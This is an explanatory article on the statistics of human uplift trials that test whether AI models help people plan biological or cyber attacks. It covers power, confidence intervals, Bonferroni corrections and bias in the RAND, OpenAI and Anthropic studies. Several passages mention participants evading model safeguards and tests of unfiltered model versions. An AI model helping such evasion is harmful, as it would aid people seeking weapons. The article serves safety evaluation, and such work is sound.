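# Statistical power and noise in human uplift trials used to check AI capability screens

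## What an uplift trial measures and why chance matters

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures the effect of access to an AI model on people's performance on a task. Experimenters give only some participants the model, then compare the two groups' results. Tasks have included programming, legal work, laboratory biology and planning exercises that stand in for the early stages of an attack. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials, concedes that "uplift" is a misnomer because not every trial finds that AI improves performance.

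Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) complain in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. RAND, a research organisation, uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. The statistics are the same whether the task is harmless or harmful.

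Uplift trials randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model. For a trial of everyday work tasks, UK AISI recruited 500 people through the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to a group with AI tools or a group without. Random assignment keeps talent, motivation and prior knowledge from differing systematically between the groups, so a difference in results must come from either the model or chance. Most of the statistics in uplift trials attempts to distinguish between the two.

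AI developers usually begin with a capability screen rather than an experiment on people. A screen is a cheap automated test of the model alone, usually a set of questions or small problems with known answers. Its score helps developers decide whether to run more expensive tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, describes this division of labour. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the document by August 2026. Under the April 2025 version, every covered model goes through automated "Scalable Evaluations" before release, which OpenAI describes as proxies for the capability of real concern. If the scores stay under thresholds set in advance, the company's safety advisory group may recommend no further action. "Deep Dives", which can include laboratory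 studies with people, supply evidence on whether the automated scores were right. A trial used this way serves as ground truth, meaning the measurement that people treat as correct when they check another one against it.

According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the check became pressing in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work. To find out, the research group Active Site put 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory tasks. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

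Benchmarks and uplift trials don't really differ much in price. METR estimates that one leading biology benchmark cost $0.4 million to build and another $2.9 million. But a benchmark's owners can run it again on every new model, whereas a trial needs fresh recruits each time. METR discounts this advantage somewhat because models now outgrow most benchmarks within months. It proposes continuing to screen every model and running perhaps two trials a year to check the screens.

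This only works if the trial's own result is reasonably exact. With a few dozen people in each group it often isn't.

### Arms, endpoints and ways to state an effect

Participants with the model form the assisted arm, and those without it form the control arm. The control arm usually has the internet, so the baseline is what a person could find without the model. An endpoint is an outcome on which the experimenters compare the arms, and the primary endpoint is the one they choose in advance to decide the trial's result.

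Some endpoints are scores, such as a mark out of 100 for a written plan. The natural summary is then the difference in means, which is the average mark in the assisted arm minus the average in the control arm. Other endpoints are yes or no, and the summary compares two proportions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the Active Site trial, whose primary endpoint was whether a participant completed the core workflow. Of the 77 novices with a model, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the 76 with the internet only. The control-arm rate is called the base rate. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and the risk ratio, which is the assisted arm's success rate divided by the control arm's, is 0.79.

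The same risk ratio can describe very different absolute increases. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% both have a risk ratio of 3, though the increases are 2 and 60 percentage points. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but a reader still needs the base rate to know how capable the assisted novices became.

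### The standard error and the confidence interval

Had Active Site run its trial again with another 153 people, the percentages would have come out differently, even with the same model and the same tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that arises from this kind of chance alone. For a difference between two means it is

SE = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

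where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of participants in the two arms and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores scatter around the average of their arm. For a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ it is

SE = √( p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂ )

Both formulas hold only when the observations are independent, so a team of three that hands in one plan counts as one observation. In both, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many people.

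A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or slightly more in small samples. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval excludes zero, the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. This means that the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, is below 0.05.

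In the Active Site numbers, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9 points worse with a model to 6 points better. The formula is crude when only a handful of people succeed, but methods designed for rare events widen the interval by only about a point on each side. The same data look far less definite on the ratio scale, where the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore excludes a gain of 15 percentage points but not a near-tripling of a very low success rate. A reader could not learn either fact from the p-value of 0.759 that Hong and colleagues report. Kelly and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish effect sizes with confidence intervals, not just p-values.

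### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Experimenters can calculate in advance how small an effect a trial of a given size is likely to detect. Power is the probability that the trial gives a statistically significant result when an effect of a stated size is real. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the trial would detect with a stated power, by convention 80%. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, showed that the minimum detectable effect is a multiple of the standard error.

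The multiple of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. To count as significant in a two-sided test, which looks for harm as well as help, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, half of all trials would produce smaller estimates by chance, so the power would be 50%. Raising the power to 80% requires a true effect 0.84 standard errors larger. Bloom preferred one-sided tests for experiments that inform a decision, which would lower the multiple to 2.49, but a two-sided test suits uplift trials because a model can mislead people or slow them down.

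Suppose a small trial has 25 people in each arm. Everyone writes a plan, experts mark the plans from 0 to 100, and the marks in each arm have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is √(400/25 + 400/25), or 5.7 points. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 16 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. If marks follow a bell curve, an effect that large means the average assisted participant scores higher than 79% of the control arm. *Power calculations*, a guide from the anti-poverty research centre J-PAL, cites the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb that an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. By that standard, a trial of this size can reliably detect only large effects.

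With nine people in each arm, the standard error rises to 9.4 points and the minimum detectable effect to 26 points, or 1.3 standard deviations. Even that is optimistic, because the experimenters also have to estimate the standard deviation from only a few people. J-PAL accounts for this by replacing 1.96 and 0.84 with somewhat larger values from Student's t distribution, which raises the minimum detectable effect for two arms of nine to 1.4 standard deviations. The average assisted participant would have to outscore about nine in ten of the control arm before the trial could reliably detect the effect.

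Yes-or-no endpoints make effects even harder to detect, because each person contributes only one success or failure. If 20% of a 25-person control arm succeeds, the assisted arm's true success rate must reach somewhere between 55% and 60% for the trial to have 80% power.

Whether 16 points is good enough depends on what size of effect would matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Amazon in which non-experts planned attacks with unconventional weapons. The researchers decided in advance to count uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the marking scale. On a 100-point scale that is 10 points, and the trial with 25 people per arm would detect a true effect of that size only about 42% of the time. The Amazon trial had 527 participants, but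 the researchers analysed four types of weapon separately, so a typical comparison was between about 45 plans written with the model and about 90 written without it. If marks varied as much as in the example, such a comparison could detect an effect of roughly 10 points, the minimum the rule requires, before the researchers' correction for testing many outcomes at once.

That correction makes significance harder to reach, and so does a stricter threshold. Kelly and colleagues recommend p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In the 25-per-arm trial, this threshold would raise the minimum detectable effect from 0.8 to a little over 1.0 standard deviations. That may be acceptable for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive. It is harder to defend when testing whether a model is dangerous, because missing a real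 effect may be worse than reporting a false one.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose the trial with 25 people per arm ends with the assisted arm 8 points ahead, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 19. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant. But the data fit an uplift of 16 points, which most people would call large, about as well as they fit no uplift. Someone who hurriedly summarized the trial as "no evidence of uplift" would leave out that possibility.

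If the true effect is 8 points, the trial's power to detect it is a little under 30%, so about seven in ten such trials would come out "not significant" even though the model helps. A difference has to exceed about 11 points to reach significance in this trial, so every significant result in the model's favour overstates the true effect by roughly 40% or more. A literature of small trials can therefore contain many falsely reassuring results and a few that exaggerate the risk.

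*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of offensive cybersecurity tasks that RAND ran for UK AISI. RAND gave AI tools to half of the 157 participants and found mostly insignificant effects on whether people completed an entire attack sequence. On the easiest of the three sequences, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it, while the difference for technically trained participants was 5 points. Even if all 157 people had been novices, the standard error of such a difference could have been as large as 8 points, and estimates from a subgroup are noisier, so the 18 points may be a substantial effect or partly luck. Almost nobody in either arm completed the harder sequences, and a task that nobody completes can't show whether AI helps, however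 many people take part.

The null result from Active Site is more informative. The upper end of its interval is about 6 or 7 points, well below the 15-point gain that METR gives as an example of a result that would change the outlook for biosecurity. Two trials can both report "no significant difference" when only one has excluded a large effect, and the upper ends of their intervals show which one.

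After a small laboratory pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies. They think these studies should instead describe in detail how AI changes the way novices work and react to errors. This is sensible advice for a pilot with a handful of volunteers, and a description of where people got stuck may well be more useful than a p-value. But it doesn't help someone who wants to check a screen, because checking a benchmark score takes another number with a known margin of error.

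### Noise and bias

Random variation in an uplift trial has many sources. The people who happen to sign up this month differ from those who would have signed up next month. Participants vary in skill, both at the task and with AI. According to METR, 40% of the participants at Active Site never uploaded an image to a model, though images might have helped with troubleshooting. Most of the practitioners behind the advice on uplift studies in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, thought participants should have some AI training or experience. The task may happen to suit the model or not. Graders disagree, so Gupta and colleagues had at least four experts rate each plan and added another when two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. When a trial has a deadline, a participant who needed one more day counts as a failure, just like one who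 never got started. The model can also change. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about noticing more and more refusals from what was nominally the same model.

The standard error reflects only part of the noise in a trial's result. It accounts for differences between participants and erratic grading, because both widen the scatter of scores within each arm. But a trial that uses one task, one time limit and one model version cannot show how much its result would have changed with another choice. Two trials of the same model can therefore differ by more than their standard errors suggest.

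All of that is noise, error that varies in direction from one repetition to the next and averages out over many. Bias is error in the same direction every time. If people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot, for example, the measured effect shrinks towards zero in every repetition. Under J-PAL's formula for diluted treatments, the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by the difference between the shares of the two arms that actually use the treatment. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, which would have reduced any measured effect by at most about 5%. Safety filters may matter more. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, so the result probably understates how much the same models could help someone with an unfiltered version.

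Larger samples reduce noise but not bias. If the 25-per-arm trial, with its standard error of 5.7 points, also has a bias of 5 points, its typical total error is 7.6 points, the square root of the sum of the two squares. Quadrupling the number of participants halves the standard error but lowers the total error only to 5.7 points, and adding more participants can't bring it below 5.

Noise becomes a bigger concern relative to bias when researchers use trials to check a screen. A bias that is the same in every trial shifts all the results by the same amount, so the models keep their order, and a good screen's scores will still match the trials' ranking of which models help people more. Noise can change that order, and it weakens the measured correlation between trial results and screen scores even when the screen is excellent. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation.

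## RAND and OpenAI in 2024: small groups, many outcomes and a disputed null result

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a trial of whether AI models help people plan biological attacks, and both reported no statistically significant effect. RAND tested two models available in summer 2023 and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from the same period, so the results provide little evidence about current models. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) gives its later assessment in the title. Later experimenters kept the trials' control arm with internet access, written answers and expert graders, and many also kept the small samples.

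### RAND: 36 people and 12 observations

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) divided 45 researchers from RAND and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific into 15 teams of three. Twelve teams made up the main comparison. Each was meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models well. RAND wrote four scenarios and assigned three teams to each. One team had only the internet, another had the internet and a model RAND calls LLM A, and the third had the internet and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan.

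Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored them individually, met for two days to discuss their differences, and then scored them again. RAND combined the biology and security scores into a "viability" score by taking the square root of their product. This penalises lopsided plans. Scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3, but 5 and 1 give only 2.2. A plan's score is only a proxy for the ability to carry it out.

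| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight assisted teams averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the control teams (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the control teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

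These tests compare 12 scores, although 36 people did the work, because the unit of analysis (what counts as one independent observation) is the team. Entering each team's score three times, once for each member, would nearly halve the standard error without adding any information. Having eight graders makes each team's score steadier but doesn't add teams. RAND correctly treated the team as the unit, but readers can easily miss this. A table in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, gives the study's sample size as 45.

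The 12 scores give a standard error of 0.46 points for the difference, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.25 to +0.80. Comparing only teams that worked on the same scenario barely changes the standard error. With so few teams, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 3.1 standard errors instead of 2.8, so the trial had 80% power only for true effects of about 1.4 points or more. That is larger than the step on RAND's scale from a plan with "significant flaws" to one with "multiple flaws".

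Mouton and colleagues put the detectable difference at about 1.0 point, but a difference that size is only just significant, and the study had 50% power to detect it. They also estimate that ten times as many teams could detect a difference of 0.22. That looks too optimistic, because the standard error would fall only to 0.14 and a difference of 0.22 would still not be significant. To detect it with 80% power, RAND would have needed about 33 times as many teams, or roughly 400 teams and 1,200 people.

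The interval is still evidence against a large average benefit from these two models. Its upper end is 0.80 points, a tenth of the range of the 1-to-9 scale, which is the minimum that Gupta and colleagues later set for material uplift in the Amazon trial. But the upper end is that low only because the assisted teams happened to score lower. If the models had truly added 0.8 points, a trial like this would have reached significance about one time in three. For LLM A alone, with four teams in each group, the interval runs from about −1.8 to +2.0 and rules out very little.

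The control arm had only four teams, so one unusual team could strongly affect its average. The control team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and RAND suspected that it had underperformed. If the graders had given that team one more point, the control average would have risen by 0.25, more than the measured effect of the models.

RAND also ran three extra teams on the third scenario, all with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The other was skilled at getting around models' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score is somewhat inflated because only four experts graded the plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 on average. Even so, Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on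 a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Walsh (2024), comparing the two studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reaches the same conclusion.

RAND says in its key findings that attack planning is beyond the models' capability, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. In the report's conclusion, it concedes that the results could not rule out a risk. The chat logs are better evidence for the stronger claim than the p-value is. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B refused less often, but its users had to check its answers. This helps explain why the models were of little use with their safeguards in place, but it doesn't show how useful they would have been without safeguards.

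### OpenAI: 100 people working alone

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of individuals, so each participant is one observation. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each cohort had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts used a special research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version, and some of them spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. Comparing the experts' gain with the students' therefore mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of refusals.

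Every participant answered five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The median participant needed about three hours, and only two of the 100 failed to finish. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and a grading rubric, and its graders did not know who had used the model. The graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the necessary details) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

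The scores were probably noisier because participants who missed an early step earned nothing for the later steps that depended on it. As Walsh points out, someone who made one early mistake and got the rest right would score much like someone who got nothing right. This grading rule is realistic, since a failed early step would also ruin a real attempt, but it turns small mistakes into large differences in score.

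Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, though OpenAI warns that these gains may partly reflect the length of model-written text. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty.

With 25 participants per arm, the minimum detectable effect is again 0.8 standard deviations, which a footnote in the OpenAI report helps convert roughly into points. According to the footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement and, with arms of this size, need a difference of at least 0.47 standard deviations to reach significance. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the standard deviation of their average accuracy was at most 1.9 points.

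If the standard deviation is 1.5 points in both cohorts, which is plausible, the standard error of each gain is 0.42 points and the minimum detectable effect is 1.2 points, or 1.1 with a one-sided test. Both measured gains are smaller than that. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 1.7 points for the experts and from −0.6 to 1.1 for the students. The students may have gained as much as the experts appeared to, and the 0.63-point gap between the cohorts is about as large as its standard error. OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" is too confident, because the experts' results are consistent with gains of well over a point.

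### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI tested each of five outcome measures on each of five tasks in two cohorts, for a total of 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, 50 tests at the 5% level would produce 2.5 false positives on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 and keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. None of the differences OpenAI measured was statistically significant at its corrected threshold.

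Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this was the wrong analysis. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one comes out significant. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether people are more accurate with the model, and could have answered it with one test on everyone's combined accuracy. OpenAI reported in a footnote that this test would have been significant. Marcus thought the mistake was probably innocent but called the resulting reassurance unfounded.

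The analysis lost power because the correction set a stricter threshold and because accuracy was split into five tasks, since a person's score on one task is noisier than their average across five. If scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of 1.5 points assumed above for the average implies one of about 2.3 points for a single task. A gain of 0.7 points in the average is enough for significance in a single one-sided test, but a gain on one task has to reach 2.1 points at the 0.001 threshold. If GPT-4 really adds 0.88 points, the test on the average would detect this about 65% of the time, and each corrected single-task test would detect it about 4% of the time.

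The choice of test can also change the conclusion, even with the same gains that OpenAI reported. The following calculations again assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Test of average accuracy | p-value | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, one-sided, no other tests | 0.022 | 0.05 | Significant |
| Experts, two-sided, no other tests | 0.044 | 0.05 | Significant |
| All 100 participants, two-sided, no other tests | 0.063 | 0.05 | Not significant |
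| Experts, one-sided, corrected for 2 cohorts | 0.022 | 0.025 | Significant |
| Experts, one-sided, corrected for 5 measures and 2 cohorts | 0.022 | 0.005 | Not significant |
| Experts, one-sided, corrected for 50 tests | 0.022 | 0.001 | Not significant |

A researcher could defend any of these, which is a good argument for correcting for multiple comparisons, or at least for being suspicious of a test that someone picks after seeing the data. OpenAI did not name total accuracy for the experts as its primary endpoint beforehand. If completeness among the students had been the striking result instead, critics could have presented that as the obvious thing to test. Kelly and colleagues also count unplanned flexibility in the analysis among the threats to trials like these. They recommend a threshold of 0.005 for new claims, which a p-value of 0.022 would miss by a wide margin.

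Marcus understates how easily chance could have put the experts with GPT-4 ahead on all five tasks. He compares the result to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the stronger biologists happened to land in the assisted arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the chance of it leading on all five without any real effect is about 1 in 10.

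Marcus also points to one task on which 4 of 25 assisted experts scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 in the control arm. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 33, and one more success in the control arm would have halved the ratio. He picked this result from ten such comparisons, five tasks in two cohorts, and the correction is meant to guard against picking the most striking of many comparisons.

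Marcus is still right on the main point. Fifty separate tests are a poor way to answer the single question of whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness presumably are. It protects against false positives, while OpenAI itself writes that false negatives may be much more harmful in tests of dangerous capabilities. The trial is best read as weak evidence of a moderate benefit to experts. OpenAI could easily have avoided the argument by naming average accuracy as the primary endpoint in advance and treating everything else as exploratory, which is close to what Marcus proposes for a follow-up.

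In the later Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues kept the correction and also required an improvement both in plans that people wrote with the model from the start and in plans that people revised with it. Only the radiological scenario met the full standard. Requiring both improvements further reduces the chance of a false alarm but makes a real effect easier to miss.

### Checking a screen against the verdict

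Suppose a developer had screened GPT-4 with a set of biology questions and the score had triggered a warning. The warning would count as a false alarm under OpenAI's corrected analysis but as correct under the pooled test. Both analyses use the same model, participants and answers, so their disagreement is not evidence about the quality of the screen.

If ten models each raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and a perfect screen flagged all ten, a trial of OpenAI's size on each model would confirm six or seven of the warnings using the pooled test. With a threshold of 0.001, the same test would confirm about one, and the perfect screen would seem wrong nine times out of ten. A useless screen that never flagged anything would agree with almost all of the results at that threshold.

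Reporting the estimate and its interval avoids most of this. The experts' gain was 0.88 points regardless of how many other tests OpenAI ran, and anyone checking a screen can compare its scores with that number and allow for the standard error. But other papers mainly repeated the verdicts on significance. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* labels both trials "No statistically significant uplift" in its table. That puts a 0.22-point loss among 12 teams in the same category as a 0.88-point gain among 50 experts, although the paper's text does mention the small samples. Gupta and colleagues make a bigger mistake by listing OpenAI's study among those without control groups or randomisation, when it had both.

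OpenAI soon used the design again for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on the successor model. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a version that did not refuse, and asked them questions that it had again developed with Gryphon Scientific. It also ran automated tests on GPT-4o, including a set of troubleshooting questions on which the model scored 69%. OpenAI therefore had screen and human trial results for the same model, but results from one model cannot show a correlation.

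Newer models score near the ceiling on the long-form questions that OpenAI built with Gryphon, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common risk limits, excludes them as a main risk indicator. Some uplift studies have since used larger samples. The 16 studies that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, but the median was 110, only slightly more than OpenAI had in 2024.

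Some trials are smaller than either original. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial in which ten novices used Beam, a new AI model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing one. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%. Both groups also had a model, so the trial had no unaided control arm against which to measure uplift.

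## Anthropic's planning trials: graded plans in place of real acquisition

Before releasing its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models in May 2025, Anthropic ran a planning trial that was hardly larger than Beam's but included a control group without AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, so refusals should not have diluted the effect as they did in RAND's trials. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven developers, lists only this trial and omits OpenAI's 2024 experiment.

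The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divides each assisted average by the control average and reports an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out danger and released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards and security measures. It released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2.

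### A confidence interval for the ratio

Anthropic gives the averages as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13%, but does not define the plus-or-minus figures in its account of the trial. They could be standard deviations of the participants' scores or half-widths of 95% confidence intervals for the averages. With nine people per arm, ±13 points means a standard error of 4.3 points for the average in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

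The uncertainty of a ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale. If the control and assisted averages are m₁ and m₂, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

SE = √( (SE₁/m₁)² + (SE₂/m₂)² )

On the first reading, the standard error of the log ratio is √( (4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)² ), or 0.19. In samples this small, a 95% interval extends 2.12 standard errors each way, so its limits are the ratio divided and multiplied by about 1.5. On the second reading, the standard error is 0.29 and the factor is 1.75.

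| Meaning of the ± figures | Opus 4 (2.53) | Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations, nine people per arm | 1.7 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Half-widths of 95% intervals | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 |

These figures assume that each person wrote a separate plan and that Anthropic assigned people to the groups at random, though it does not mention doing so. The logarithmic formula is also rough when the control average is this noisy. Fieller's method, which is more accurate when the denominator is uncertain, gives intervals for Opus 4 of 1.8 to 4.1 on the first reading and 1.6 to 5.4 on the second.

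All of these intervals for Opus 4 exclude 1, so the model almost certainly helped people write plans that scored higher. The gain was 38 points, with an interval of 25 to 51 points on the first reading and 20 to 56 on the second. But every interval for the ratio includes the lower threshold of 2.8, so we can't tell from the trial whether Opus 4 is above or below it. Only the widest interval includes the upper threshold of 5.

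The control arm contributes 86% of the variance because its average is so low. If a single control participant had scored 23 points lower, the control average would have been 22.5% instead of 25%, and the ratio would have been 2.8.

The upper threshold may also have been unreachable. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, point out that five times a control average of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model, however dangerous, could have exceeded a ratio of 4 in this trial. Anthropic's alternative criterion is "raw uplift ≥ 0.8". If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was unreachable too. If it means an average score of 80%, it corresponds to a ratio of 3.2, which the trial does not rule out.

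### Acting on an inconclusive result

Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 precautionary and provisional. It had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to build such weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. This is a reasonable way to use a noisy trial. Safeguards can be justified without proof of danger if the probability of danger, multiplied by the harm they would prevent, exceeds the burden they impose. If the trial were the only evidence about the ratio, the chance that the true value exceeds 2.8 would be about 30% on the first reading of the ± figures and 36% on the second, and a company that waited for statistical significance would be treating that chance as zero.

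The decision also rested on three days of questioning of the models by Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the acquisition process, while Sonnet 4 improved only somewhat on its predecessor. Ho and Berg conclude that developers' biological evaluations provide no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build weapons. They still think Anthropic was "largely justified", because the same evaluations show that the risk is plausible and cannot rule it out.

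When trials are small, this precaution often fails acceptable models. With nine people per arm, the interval falls entirely below 2.8 only if the measured ratio is under about 1.9, or 1.6 on the second reading. A model with a true ratio of 2, which Anthropic would consider acceptable, would fail more than half the time. A developer who follows the rule strictly will therefore put safeguards on many models that don't need them. A bigger trial would avoid this, and the savings would offset part of its expense.

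Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4, though on the second reading Sonnet 4's interval also includes 2.8. The trial used an early version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one, so the measured ratio may be too low. The specialists' milder findings support releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 better than the ratio does.

### What a graded plan captures

To acquire a biological weapon, a person would have to find the relevant information, make a plan, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and keep going after failures. The trial covers the first two steps. A rubric can award marks for describing how to obtain something, but no participant obtained anything or did any laboratory work. The plan is a proxy endpoint, an outcome the experimenters measure because they cannot measure the one they care about.

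Anthropic acknowledges that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the trials at least show that a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. The same article mentions an eight-person laboratory pilot that found no uplift, though the tasks were basic and both groups did well.

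The gap between plan and acquisition can bias the result in either direction. If laboratory work is the main obstacle, a better plan barely changes the chances of success, and the trial overstates the danger. If a model is most useful for working out why an experiment failed, the trial misses most of the model's value. The two-day trial also gave participants much less time than a determined attacker would have.

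Even as a measure of planning, the average score is hard to translate into a chance of success. Suppose a plan has five essential steps, and people in the control arm get each one right 25% of the time and people with the model 63%. If the steps are independent, about 0.1% of control participants and 10% of assisted participants would get all five right. The ratio of complete successes would be about 100, although the ratio of average scores is 2.5. In the trial, every participant made at least one critical error, so both arms had zero complete successes and the ratio is undefined.

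More participants would not show how plan scores relate to real acquisition. With 900 people per arm and a standard deviation of 13 points, the interval for Opus 4 would shrink to roughly 2.4 to 2.6, below the 2.8 threshold, but it would still be an interval for the ratio of plan scores.

Grading also adds noise, and having more participants reduces the random part of it. If graders' random errors had a standard deviation of 8 points and contributed to the 13-point scatter, perfect grading would reduce the scatter to about 10 points and the standard error by a fifth. Doubling the number of participants would reduce the standard error by 29%.

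Errors that all plans share do not average out. If Deloitte's graders had been 5 points harsher on every plan, the average scores would have been 20% and 58%. The difference would still have been 38 points, but the ratio would have risen from 2.5 to 2.9 and crossed the threshold. A ratio of scores only makes sense if zero on the rubric means no capability.

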